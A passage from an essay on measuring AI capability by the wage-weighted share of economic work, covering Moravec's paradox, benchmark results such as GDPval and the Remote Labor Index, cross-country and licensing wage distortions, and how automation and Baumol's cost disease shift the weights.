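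Suppose the three-occupation economy gains 20 telephone fraudsters who earn $30 an hour, and the machine can do 90% of their work. The machine's score rises from 60% to 67.5%. If "valuable" means good for society, this is absurd, because the score rises on account of an ability to cheat people. The rise makes more sense as a measure of capability, because a machine that can commit fraud can plan and persuade. Giving harmful work a negative weight would be worse, because the machine's score would fall as it got better at that work.

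Including harmful work also creates a problem for testers. If the machine is able to commit fraud but its developer has trained it to refuse, it gets zero for that part of the test and fails with 45% overall. Testers who want to measure capability would have to test a version without the refusals or leave such work out.

Defenders of measuring only paid work can reply that every measure needs a boundary, and that people can at least check what is paid. Two researchers may disagree about whether advertising does any good, but they can look up the same wage bill for it. If testers could exclude work they considered harmful or add unpaid work they considered important, they could also choose the additions that gave the result they wanted. The household examples show how easy that would be, since the same machine scored from 47.5% to 63%.

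This is a good argument against letting each tester decide privately what counts as work, but there are public criteria other than payment. Statistical offices publish time-use surveys and estimates of household production, and testers could announce in advance which they would include.

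## Moravec's paradox: whether well-paid work is hard for machines

A public rule about which work counts doesn't settle how much each piece should count. Wages would be sensible weights for a measure of capability if better-paid work were usually harder for machines, because a high score would then show that a machine could do difficult things. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to doubt that link between pay and difficulty. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes his claim that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or checkers fairly easily, but that giving them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. AI researchers call this observation Moravec's paradox. For example, Deep Blue chose the moves that beat the world chess champion, but a person had to move the pieces.

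Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors sensed and moved for up to a billion years, and natural selection made us so good at both that they feel effortless. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are still bad at it, so it seems hard, but in his view it is "not all that intrinsically difficult". If he was right, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to its machine difficulty, meaning how hard it is for AI systems at a given date.

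### How a common ability comes to pay little

Because of Moravec's paradox, a wage-weighted score may give the least weight to some of the work that is hardest for machines. Natural selection tends to make a vital ability both excellent and common. Engineers find an excellent ability hard to match, and employers pay little extra for one that nearly everyone has, such as climbing stairs.

Ege Erdil develops the evolutionary part of this argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), a newsletter for the research group Epoch AI. He thinks an ability's age can't fully explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is very old, for example, but computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do.

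Erdil starts by asking why the brain still beats AI systems at some tasks. He estimates that it performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as one H100, a chip widely used for AI. By age 30, after about a billion seconds, that adds up to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. The most capable AI systems already use at least that much computation in training, and much more data than a person ever sees. So the brain must be using better algorithms for the tasks that people still do better.

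Evolution can supply these algorithms only indirectly. By Erdil's figures, recording the strength of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, or 250,000 times less. Genes therefore can't specify what each connection does, but they can specify how the brain is built and how it learns. Natural selection improves that design slowly, and mostly for abilities that are both ancient and important for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is ancient, but being good at it gave an animal little advantage while the rest of its species was bad at it. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent for natural selection to have improved it much.

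According to Erdil, the result surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. A few mathematicians may be ten times as productive as their colleagues, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. Where natural selection has been strong, nearly everyone performs at a similar, high level, so the task looks easy. He therefore expects that, among tasks people have trained for equally long, machines will first master those in which the best people are furthest ahead of the median.

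Erdil does not discuss wages, but a large gap between the best and the median worker also makes good workers scarce, which tends to raise their pay. His forecasts partly fit the idea that well-paid work will be easier for machines. He expects early automation of software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, and some of what senior managers do. He expects the same for writing novels and composing music, which pay most people badly. He expects the jobs of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, among others, to take longer to automate.

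Surgeons are among the best-paid workers in the United States, and their work is also hard for machines. But the pay may reward one part of the job while another part makes it hard to automate. Few people have a surgeon's medical knowledge, which a language model can largely learn from text. A robot would also need the surgeon's manual skill and eyesight. A wage covers the whole job, so it can't show which part is hard for a machine.

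### Which tasks researchers notice

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. Testing it would require rating a sample of tasks by how hard they are for people and for machines, and the result would depend on which tasks were chosen. Some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe, are easy for both, and others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. AI researchers seldom discuss either kind. They are more interested in tasks that people can do and machines can't yet, such as playing soccer, and tasks that machines do much better than people, such as searching the web.

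Moravec's paradox could arise solely from researchers ignoring tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both. In a hypothetical set of 400 tasks, 100 are easy for both, 100 are hard for both, 100 are hard only for people, and 100 are hard only for machines. Across the whole set, a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. But if researchers ignore the first 200 tasks, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

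*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* concludes, more modestly, that the two kinds of difficulty are poorly aligned, not opposites. Erdil thinks they are related. He believes brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, and that natural selection has obscured a correlation we would otherwise see.

A list of paid work partly answers Narayanan's objection, because AI researchers didn't choose what is on it. But employers also shape the list, because they tend to stop paying people for tasks that are easy for both people and machines. Mazeika and colleagues mention the human calculators whose job disappeared when electronic calculators arrived. The simple work that people still get paid for is therefore disproportionately work that machines could not do, or could not do cheaply. This selection would produce something like Moravec's pattern among today's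 jobs even if evolution had nothing to do with it.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked in narrow domains with complete rules and broke down in real situations, where reasoning requires common sense. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast with Erdil, treats common sense and agency as hard for machines. If open-ended reasoning depends on common sense, it will be hard for machines as long as common sense is.

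Narayanan suggests that a lack of checkable answers may be what limits AI. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but nobody can give a system equally fast and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. Medical reasoning may be limited differently, by how much medical knowledge exists.

Computer vision is the clearest case where a forecast based on evolutionary age was wrong. People once cited it as an example of Moravec's paradox, but AI's ability to recognise objects improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors. Narayanan notes that most of the underlying ideas already existed when Moravec was writing. Researchers had since found enough computing power to make them work.

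Law is a less decisive case. Legal reasoning is recent in evolutionary terms, which suggests that it should be easy for machines, but the lack of reliable feedback suggests the opposite. Narayanan said in January 2026 that AI still could not replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law. The following month, the best model passed only about 30% of the tasks in APEX-Agents, which is consistent with his view, though the tasks covered banking and consulting as well as law.

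The two accounts overlap. Erdil also gives weight to data, and expects early progress in software partly because there is so much code to learn from. Programming is a recent human skill, and code is plentiful and easy to check, so both accounts predict that machines will be good at it. But none of this explains programmers' salaries, since employers don't pay more for code just because a computer can test it.

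### Driving, lifting and other physical work

People who accept Moravec's paradox often assume that robots will not threaten jobs for a long time. Narayanan calls this "false comfort", because a breakthrough in robotics could be as sudden as the one in computer vision.

Driving is physical work that machines can already do. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Driverless cars and trucks are now in use, and Narayanan considers the cars much safer than human drivers. Most adults can learn to drive, so driverless cars show that engineers can reproduce common human abilities, and that doing so can take a long time. But success at driving is weak evidence that a robot could soon do an aide's job, because a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake without hitting anything, whereas an aide has to wash and dress people who may be frail, frightened or uncooperative.

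GDPval and the Remote Labor Index exclude physical work, so neither would measure progress in care robots. A score for the whole economy would have to include physical work too, and performance on it can't be inferred from results on desk work.

Wage weights would also understate a breakthrough in care robots. In the three-occupation example, suppose a new robot raises the machine's success at care from 0.1 to 0.6 and changes nothing else.

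| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage-weighted score | 60% | 77% | 17 points |
| Score weighted by hours | 41% | 70% | 29 points |

The robot takes over half of the work that 40 of the 70 workers do, but the wage-weighted score gives all their work a weight of only one third.

### Exposure rises with pay, mostly because of desk work

Forecasts of which jobs are most exposed to automation have shifted from low-paid to better-paid work. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, estimated that low-paid occupations were the most likely to be computerised. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* links their forecast to the idea that programmers must plan for every contingency to automate a task, an idea that later methods overturned. In 2023, *GPTs are GPTs* found that jobs at all wage levels were exposed to language models, but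 that better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed.

Newer research suggests that much of this pattern comes from the difference between desk work and other work. Gan cites a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, which found that an occupation's exposure to AI is highly correlated with its exposure to working from home. According to Dingel and Neiman's figures, jobs that people can do from home pay about 45% more on average than the rest. A language model can work on documents but can't do physical work, so better-paid occupations will tend to have high exposure scores even if pay has no direct connection with how hard the work is for machines.

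Within desk work, the relationship with pay is much less clear. Somerstep and colleagues found that people in their sample used chatbots heavily for programming and finance, which usually pay well, but also for the arts, which often pay poorly. Legal services had the lowest use of any white-collar field, and Anthropic had found the same in its data. But lawyers may avoid chatbots for reasons other than poor results.

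Freelance platforms offer some evidence that simpler and probably lower-paid desk work is easier to automate. According to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance markets, Upwork said AI was hurting demand for contracts worth $500 or less in the first quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, the number of entry-level projects on the platform fell 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for all projects. If beginners charge less per hour, as they presumably do, this is the opposite of what Moravec's paradox suggests.

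However, falling demand does not measure what AI can do. A client might accept a slightly worse translation from a chatbot to save $50 but still hire a professional for a $5,000 project because mistakes would be costly. The $500 threshold also applies to the price of the whole contract, so a short job can fall below it even when the hourly rate is high.

### Time, price and hourly pay

A project's price is the number of hours it takes multiplied by the hourly rate, and each of the three can have a different relationship with machine failure. Here are three invented projects that all cost $200:

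| Project | Hours | Hourly rate | Price | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a contract clause | 2 | $100 | $200 | Passes |
| Build a sales spreadsheet | 5 | $40 | $200 | Passes |
| Transcribe a piece of music | 10 | $20 | $200 | Fails |

All three projects have the same price, so price can't predict which one the agent will fail. The agent fails at the longest project, which therefore has the lowest hourly rate. Judging by time alone suggests that more demanding work is harder for the agent, while judging by hourly pay alone suggests the opposite.

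The best evidence from real test suites is about how long tasks take. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks that would take a professional less than two hours, and that their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Win rates probably fall with dollar value too, because a task's dollar value depends mostly on its length. But neither pattern shows whether models do worse in occupations with high hourly pay, and the results by sector don't either. The best models came close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but each of these sectors mixes well-paid and badly paid occupations. Retail, for instance, includes both pharmacists and shop supervisors.

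The Remote Labor Index gave a different result in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long they had taken the professionals and found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models could not complete some projects that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours. The Center therefore decided not to summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of human task that it can reliably complete.

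The mix of projects may explain much of the difference between the two suites. Suppose an agent completes 60% of short coding projects and 40% of long ones, but only 10% of short music projects and none of the long ones. If coding makes up a fifth of the short projects and half of the long ones, and music makes up the rest, the agent completes 20% of the short projects and 20% of the long ones. Length then appears not to matter, even though longer projects are harder in both fields. The Center says that longer work does tend to be harder for AI within some fields, such as coding.

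The July results were also too sparse to rule out a moderate decline. Claude Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240 projects, more than any other model at the time. If the projects were divided into four equal groups by length, each group of 60 would have about ten successes. The margin of error for each group's success rate would be about nine percentage points, so a true fall from 20% to 12% could easily look flat.

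Mertens and colleagues had far more data on text-based tasks and found that AI's success rate declined gently as tasks got longer. They contrast "crashing waves", in which success drops steeply with task length, with "rising tides", in which it drops only slightly and AI improves at short and long tasks together. Their results look more like a rising tide, though the slope differs between families of jobs. The time a task takes a person is therefore some guide to how hard it is for a machine, but a much better one within a single kind of work than across the economy.

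There is less evidence on results by price. When the Remote Labor Index launched, the six agents in its main results completed 25 projects and earned $5,768 in total, counting a project once for each agent that completed it. That is about $231 per completion, compared with an average price of $633 across all the projects. This doesn't show that expensive projects were harder, because a few very large projects raise the average, and most small samples would miss them even if price made no difference. The 99 projects that Claude Fable 5.2 completed in November would provide a much better test.

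Comparing hourly pay across GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is even less reliable. GDPval's tasks are worth about $45 per hour of professional work, and the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects about $22. GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in about 39% of comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. The suites differ in too many other ways for these results to show that better-paid work is easier for AI. Somerstep and colleagues attribute the conflicting results partly to each team having created its own tasks. The freelance projects were also longer on average and involved much more video, sound and 3D modelling.

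The failures on those freelance projects lend some support to Moravec's idea, even though all the work was digital. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often could not check and correct their own work when this required watching, listening to or interacting with the result, as in architecture and game development. In November, the hardest projects still included 3D models of houses that had to look right from every side, according to Welingelichte Kringen. A person can see at a glance that a window has moved between two pictures, and few clients would pay extra for that ability. But these failures also fit Narayanan's explanation, since the agents lacked a reliable way to check their answers.

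### Which way wage weights tilt the score

Wage weights raise a machine's score when it does better in well-paid work than in badly paid work. If everyone works the same hours, the size of the effect is

wage-weighted score − score by workers = Cov(wage, success) / average wage

Cov is the covariance, across all workers, between a worker's wage and the machine's success in that worker's occupation. It multiplies each worker's wage minus the average wage by the machine's success in that occupation minus its average success, then averages the products. In the three-occupation example, the covariance is $4.78 and the average wage is $25.71, so the wage-weighted score is about 19 percentage points higher than the score by workers.

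Weighting by wages doesn't raise every machine's score. A machine with success rates of 0.1 at software, 0.8 at clerical work and 0.9 at care would also score 60% when weighted by wages, but 76% when weighted by number of workers. Its wage-weighted score would be the same as the original machine's, although it could do nearly twice as many hours of the economy's work.

Language models resemble the original machine. Weighting by wages can raise their scores even if they turn out to be better at low-paid desk work than at well-paid desk work, because so much low-paid work is physical. If the original machine's success were 0.6 for developers and 0.9 for clerks, it would score 53% weighted by wages and 40% weighted by number of workers.

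The effect is probably smaller in the United States than in the invented economy. Suppose a machine succeeds at a share p of the work in jobs that people can do from home and a share q of the work in all other jobs, regardless of pay within each group. Dingel and Neiman put 46% of wages and 37% of jobs in the first group, so the difference between the machine's two scores is

(0.46p + 0.54q) − (0.37p + 0.63q) = 0.09 × (p − q)

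So the difference between these two groups of jobs can raise the score by at most nine percentage points, although pay differences within each group could increase or reduce that. Nine points can still decide whether a machine counts as doing "most" of the work. A machine that did everything in the first group and a tenth of the work in the second would score 51% by wages but only 43% by jobs.

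## Pay differences caused by laws, bargaining and countries

The nine-point limit comes from American wages, but the same work pays very different amounts in different countries. Ashenfelter (2012), in *Comparing Real Wage Rates*, collected pay and prices at McDonald's restaurants in over 60 countries. He chose McDonald's because its 600-page manual makes the work of a crew member almost identical everywhere. These are some of his figures for 2007, with wages and prices converted to dollars at the exchange rates of the time:

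| | Crew member's hourly pay | Price of a Big Mac | Big Macs per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | $9.44 | $4.23 | 2.23 |
| Japan | $7.37 | $2.39 | 3.09 |
| United States | $7.33 | $3.04 | 2.41 |
| China | $0.81 | $1.42 | 0.57 |
| India | $0.46 | $1.29 | 0.35 |

An American McDonald's crew member earned 16 times as much as an Indian one in dollars, and 7 times as much when measured by how many Big Macs their pay could buy. In slides from a later talk, Ashenfelter (2016) showed that pay at Starbucks varied across 36 countries in almost exactly the same way as pay at McDonald's.

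Ashenfelter attributes the gaps almost entirely to differences in the productivity of whole economies, not in workers' skills. A restaurant in Delhi has to match what other local employers offer, and in a poorer economy they offer little. On this account, the Indian wage correctly reflects what an hour of labour costs in India. But a robot that could run the kitchen would need the same abilities in Delhi as in Chicago. If testers pooled the two countries' wages in dollars, an hour of kitchen work in Chicago would count as much as 16 hours of the same work in Delhi.

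### Workers who move abroad, and work that crosses borders

While Ashenfelter held the job constant, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2016) came close to holding the worker constant in *Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers*. Using data from around 2000, they compared about 620,000 people who had moved to the United States from 42 developing countries with about 890,000 people who worked in those countries. They focused on men aged 35 to 39 with 9 to 12 years of schooling from their home country. In the median country, the men who had moved earned 4.5 times as much as similar men at home after adjusting for prices, and 13.9 times as much at official exchange rates.

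People who emigrate may be more able or ambitious than those who stay, which would exaggerate the gap. Clemens and colleagues therefore calculated how small the ratio could be if unobserved differences between the two groups, such as ambition, mattered as much as observed ones, such as education. This lower bound averaged 5.65, weighted by each country's working-age population, and ranged from 1.7 for Morocco to 16.4 for Yemen. They also looked at 11 earlier comparisons that had recorded migrants' pay before they left, and found that unobserved differences had inflated the ratio by a factor of at most 1.36. Dividing the median ratio of 4.5 by 1.36 still leaves 3.3.

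The exact figures depend on the method. *The Place Premium*, an earlier version of the research, put the highest ratio at 8.4, for Nigeria. The comparison also doesn't hold the work constant, since a man who repaired cars at home might clean offices in the United States. But the comparison does make it hard to argue that McDonald's pays its Indian staff less because they are less able.

Pay differs between workers' countries even in online work, where a client can hire anyone with a computer. Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues (2023), in *The International Price of Remote Work*, studied about 100,000 workers on one of the largest online job platforms. In 87% of the jobs, the worker and the client were in different countries. Indian workers earned about a third as much per hour as American ones. The worker's country accounted for 31% of the variation in pay, and the client's country for only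 0.04%.

Pay on the platform differed much less between countries than local incomes do. Among workers with similar experience, client ratings, occupations and scores on the platform's skill tests, those from a country with ten times the GDP per person earned about 66% more, or about 41% more when working for the same employer. Workers in richer countries might still be better in ways the data don't capture.

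To test this, Brinatti and colleagues looked at changes in exchange rates. When a currency fell 10% against the dollar, workers in that country charged about 2% less in dollars. Their skills presumably hadn't changed with the currency, so local conditions must explain at least part of the gap. If local jobs pay less in dollars, people will accept less for remote work too.

This affects suites such as the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelancers' prices. In the earlier example of three freelance projects, agent A earned only 15% of the total because it failed at the $1,700 animation. If the client had hired an Indian animator at a third of the price, agent A would have earned 35% of the total for the same work on the same projects.

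### Licences, generous employers and women's work

Within a country, laws can change what an occupation pays. About one in five American workers has an occupational licence, and states often differ in which occupations need one. Dental assistants need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used these differences to estimate that when a state goes from licensing nobody in an occupation to licensing everybody, hourly pay rises 15% and hours per worker rise 3%, but employment falls 29%.

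The wage bill depends on all three, so it falls by about 16% (1.15 × 1.03 × 0.71 = 0.84). A licence therefore gives each hour of the work more weight in a wage-weighted score but gives the occupation as a whole less. If the three-occupation economy licensed its aides, their wage bill would drop from $600 to about $505 an hour. The machine's score would rise from 60% to about 63%, assuming the people who could no longer work as aides did not take other paid jobs.

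Keeping competitors out explains only part of the higher pay. Licensing also adds about 0.4 years of schooling on average, and customers value the licensed work more, which makes up for about 80% of the higher price they pay. The estimates don't apply to doctors or lawyers, because every state licenses them and there are no unlicensed states to compare.

Employers also pay different amounts to similar people. *Workplace heterogeneity and the rise of West German wage inequality* (Card, Heining and Kline, 2013) separates the part of pay that depends on the worker from the part that depends on the workplace. The premiums that some workplaces pay became more unequal, and highly paid workers became more concentrated in the workplaces with high premiums. Together, these changes explain a large share of the growth in pay gaps between occupations.

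An occupation's average pay can be high partly because its members work for generous employers. If $10 of the developers' $60 came from their employers' generosity, paying them $50 instead would reduce the machine's score from 60% to 58%.

Pay may also depend on who does the work. In *Occupational Feminization and Pay*, Levanon, England and Allison (2009) followed American occupations through the censuses from 1950 to 2000. They found substantial evidence that an occupation's pay falls after more women enter it, but little evidence that women enter occupations because pay there has fallen. They compared each occupation with itself over time, so lasting differences in skill between occupations can't explain the result, although changes in the work might explain some of it.

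This could raise or lower a machine's score, because women do much of the work that language models are good at and much of the work they can't do. Suppose that most of the clerks and aides in the example are women, and that they earn 20% less than they would if most of them were men. Correcting the aides' pay alone would lower the score from 60% to 56%. Correcting the clerks' pay too would raise it to 58%.

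### The same machine under flatter pay

Unions and minimum wages can change the pay of many occupations at once. Ashenfelter found that in rich countries with high wage floors, McDonald's pay was high compared with pay in manufacturing. In Denmark, where unions and employers negotiate the floors, a McDonald's crew member earned almost $19 an hour in 2007, 2.57 times as much as an American one.

Suppose the three-occupation economy has a much flatter pay scale, but the same workers and the same machine.

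| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Wage bill per hour | Weight | Machine's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | $45 | $450 | 20% | 0.9 |
| Clerks | 20 | $30 | $600 | 27% | 0.8 |
| Care aides | 40 | $30 | $1,200 | 53% | 0.1 |

The machine now does work worth $1,005 out of $2,250, so it scores 44.7% instead of 60% and no longer does "most" of the work. The same machine would therefore count as AGI in the first country but not in the second.

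In the example, all 40 aides keep their jobs after their pay doubles. If clients instead bought half as many hours of care, the aides' wage bill would return to $600 and the score would be 57%. The effect of flatter pay on a real score would therefore depend on changes in employment as well as wages.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

No set of wages is free of distortions like these, so it matters how much they change the overall score. Let dᵢ be the relative error in an occupation's wage bill. It is 0.2, for instance, if the wage bill is 20% higher than it would be without the distortion. If the score with correct weights is S, the errors change it by

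change in S = Cov(d, s) / (1 + average d)

The covariance and the average both use the correct weights, and s is the machine's success in each occupation, as before. If every occupation is overpaid by the same percentage, the covariance is zero and the score doesn't change. The score changes only if the percentage errors in pay tend to be larger or smaller in occupations where the machine does well.

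The flatter pay scale is an example. If we treat the original wages as correct, d is −0.25 for developers, 0 for clerks and 1 for aides. The average is 0.25 and the covariance is about −0.192, so the score changes by −0.192 / 1.25, or −15.3 percentage points. This is close to the largest change that errors of this size can cause, because the machine does worst in the occupation whose pay rises and best in the one whose pay falls.

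Random errors do much less damage when there are many occupations. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 30% and an average of zero, and the machine's success varies between occupations with a standard deviation of 0.35. If the errors have nothing to do with the machine's success or with each other, the typical change in the score over n equally weighted occupations is

0.30 × 0.35 / √n

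If instead the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with success, the expected change is 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.35, which does not depend on n.

| Occupations | Typical change, independent errors | Expected change, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 points | 5 points |
| 44 | 1.6 points | 5 points |
| 800 | 0.4 points | 5 points |

Adding occupations cancels out the independent errors but not the correlated ones. A correlation of −0.5 would lower the score by as much as a correlation of 0.5 raises it.

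Real wage bills are very unequal, so random errors matter somewhat more than the table shows. If we weighted GDPval's 44 occupations by total pay, they would give no more precision than about 19 equally weighted ones, and the typical change from random errors would be at least 2.4 points. Occupations may also share errors, because a hospital chain that underpays its nurses probably underpays its technicians and porters too.

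A distortion therefore matters mostly if it favours work that machines do well. Licensing by itself probably can't change a score for the whole economy very much. Suppose licensed workers earn a fifth of all wages, and their licences raise their pay by 15% without changing employment. Even if a machine could do all the licensed work and none of the rest, or the reverse, the licences would change its score by only about two percentage points. The change could be larger if licences raise the pay of doctors and lawyers by much more than 15%.

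A distortion that raised pay for desk work in general would be more serious. The pay gap between remote and other jobs adds at most nine points to the score of a machine that can do only remote work. If a third of that gap came from generous employers, stronger bargaining positions and the low pay of women who do physical care, removing that part would lower the score by up to three points. Nobody has measured the actual share. Losing three points would put a machine at 51% below half, though it would hardly matter for one at 80%.

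Calling these differences "errors" also assumes that there is a correct wage. For licences or employers' premiums, one can at least imagine what the job would pay without them. The correct wage for a McDonald's crew member is much less clear, since $7.33 and $0.46 may each be an accurate price for labour in the country where it is paid. Testers can still use the formula to calculate how far the score would move if they switched from one country's pay to another's, but not to determine which is right.

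### Exchange rates and the choice of country

Exchange rates affect the score when testers combine countries to estimate how much of the world's work a machine can do. They don't affect a single country's score, because converting the currency multiplies every wage by the same number.

Suppose the original three-occupation economy, with its wage bill of $1,800 an hour, has a poorer neighbour. Most people there do physical work, and the machine scores only 30%. The neighbour's wage bill is $600 an hour at the official exchange rate, but prices there are much lower, so those wages buy as much as $1,500 would in the richer country.

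| Conversion | Neighbour's wage bill | Machine's score for both countries |
|---|---|---|
| Official exchange rate | $600 | 52.5% |
| Purchasing power | $1,500 | 46.4% |

The machine does most of the two countries' work by value at the official exchange rate, but not after adjusting for purchasing power. The 2.5-fold gap between the two conversions is realistic, since a Big Mac cost about 2.4 times as much in the United States as in India in 2007.

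Exchange rates can also make the same work seem to gain and lose value at once. Between 2007 and 2011, the pay of a McDonald's crew member in Japan rose 46% in dollars, but the number of Big Macs it could buy fell 28%.

Adjusting for purchasing power avoids some of these swings and better reflects how well workers live, but it requires choosing which goods to price. Ashenfelter describes a comparison of labourers in London and Canton in 1704. Measured in silver, the London wage was 3.67 times as high. The London labourer was 22% better off if measured by the goods an English household typically bought, which cost 3 times as much in London, but 25% worse off if measured by the goods a Chinese household bought, which cost 4.91 times as much in London. Economists can average the two results, but the average is a convention.

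Test suites such as GDPval avoid these problems by using only American data. This is partly for convenience, but it also means that anyone can calculate the same weights from the official US wage statistics for a stated year. A global score would depend on much poorer data. Ashenfelter quotes two economists who had tried to standardise the International Labour Organization's wage survey, which goes back to 1924. They found that hardly anyone used it because it had so many problems.

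Wage data also cover less of the work in poorer countries. Clemens and colleagues point out that their samples include only wage workers, leaving out self-employed farmers and small informal traders. The US survey also omits the self-employed, but they are a much smaller part of the American workforce. A global wage-weighted score could leave out much of the world's farming while appearing to cover everybody.

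Pay for the same kind of work also varies within a country. *The U.S. Low-Wage Structure* (Ashenfelter and Jurajda, 2024) found large and growing differences between US counties in what McDonald's paid for the same job from 2016 to 2023. Brinatti and colleagues found that even online workers asked for more if they lived in richer states. National statistics average over these differences, which is acceptable for describing the American wage bill.

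A score based on American data supports only a claim about American work, but OpenAI's Charter doesn't name a country. A machine that did 55% of American work by value might do a much smaller share in a country where most people farm, and possibly a larger share in one whose economy depends on banking and software. Testers can partly address this by naming the country and year with each score, which makes the result reproducible but doesn't make the weights right. The 60% and the 44.7% in the example are equally reproducible, and someone who reports only the 60% still has to explain why an aide's hour should count for a quarter of a developer's instead of two thirds.

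## How the measure moves when automation changes prices

Even a score for a stated country and year will go out of date, partly because the machines it measures change the prices it is based on. When a machine takes over a task, competition tends to push the task's price down towards what the machine costs to run. If testers then use the new price, success at the task counts for less, so the machine's score can fall even though it is as capable as before.

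The size of the drop depends on whether testers weight a task by everything buyers spend on it or only by the wages people earn from it. The three-occupation example can treat these amounts as the same while people do all the work. Once machines do some of it, testers have to choose, because buyers' spending now includes payment for machine work. With wage weights, a task that machines have taken over completely no longer counts toward the score.

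Suppose employers in the example give the machine all the work it does well enough, and the people who did that work find no other jobs. Wages fall to $60 an hour for developers, $120 for clerks and $540 for aides, or $720 in total. If testers keep their old tasks and update only the wages, the machine's score falls from 60% to 28%. If they also draw new tasks from the jobs that remain, it scores 0%, because people now do only the work the machine can't.

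A machine can therefore score well on this measure only while employers are slow to use it. Nilsson asked what machines could automate, not what they have automated, but that doesn't solve the problem if the weights come from a later year's payroll, which would already reflect any automation.

US evidence suggests that automation shrinks an occupation's wage bill. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled workers' tasks, such as a 1976 patent for a machine that processes mail. They counted it as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, such as a 1999 patent on strengthening fingernails, which they linked to nail technicians. Employment and wage bills fell in occupations exposed to automation and grew in those exposed to augmentation.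 Many occupations had plenty of both kinds of patent, so the two effects can partly cancel out.

The fall in entry-level projects on Upwork in the first half of 2026 also suggests this, but it doesn't show whether the work itself had become cheaper.

### Tractors and the weights of 1800

Farming shows how much the date of the weights can matter. In 1800 most people worked on the land. Suppose that farm work made up 75% of all work by value then and makes up 2% now, and that today's farm machines can do 80% of it and nothing else. They would score 60% using the 1800 weights and 1.6% using today's.

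Farm machinery does most economically valuable work if tasks are weighted by their economic value in 1800, but nobody thinks the machinery is generally intelligent. Tom Davidson, who forecasts AI progress, makes a similar point in his blog post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He suggests that we may already have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, using methods that don't bring us close to automating all of them. The 80% is a guess, but the argument only requires the share to be more than half.

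A tractor needs a driver, so it arguably isn't "highly autonomous", and it also did a good deal of work that people had never done. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, cites research on how tractors gradually replaced horses on American farms between 1910 and 1960. But these objections to the tractor example apply only to past machines. A fleet of driverless farm machines would be autonomous and would do the work that people did in 1800, but would be no use for anything else.

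Doing most of the work doesn't require much breadth when one sector makes up most of the economy. Today's economy is less concentrated. The largest comparable block is jobs that people can do from home, which account for 46% of US wages on Dingel and Neiman's figures. Those jobs differ from one another far more than ploughing and threshing do.

Under today's weights, the harvester scores only 2%, so it doesn't count as general. But the low score is a poor reason to exclude it, because a robot that could do everything a farmer did in 1800, including mending fences, delivering calves and judging the weather, would score the same.

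### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol explained why the work that machines do well tends to shrink as a share of the economy. His best-known illustration was a string quartet, which needs as long to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker with modern machines produces many times as much. As factory wages rise, musicians' pay has to rise too, or fewer people will become musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

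Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the idea on industry data for 1948 to 2001. Relative prices clearly rose in industries where technology stagnated, as Baumol had predicted. Output in those industries also fell relative to the rest of the economy, which suggests that buyers cut back somewhat as prices rose. A later review, *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, argues that the model still explains why prices tend to rise faster for services such as health and education than for goods.

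In a score based on current prices, care work can therefore gain weight just because machines got better at something else. Whether it does depends on how much less care clients buy when its price rises. If the price of care rises 10% and clients buy 5% less, they spend more on care than before, but if they buy 20% less, they spend less.

### How readily buyers substitute

The buyers' response depends on how readily they replace one kind of work with another, which is σ in Jones and Tonetti's model. The share of spending that goes to task i is proportional to

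aᵢ × pᵢ^(1−σ)

where pᵢ is the task's price and aᵢ is a constant that reflects how much buyers want it. At σ = 0, buyers want tasks in fixed proportions, so if one task's price falls by 90%, spending on it falls by 90% relative to the others. At σ = 1, they buy enough extra of the cheaper task to keep its share of spending the same. When σ is above 1, the cheaper task's share rises.

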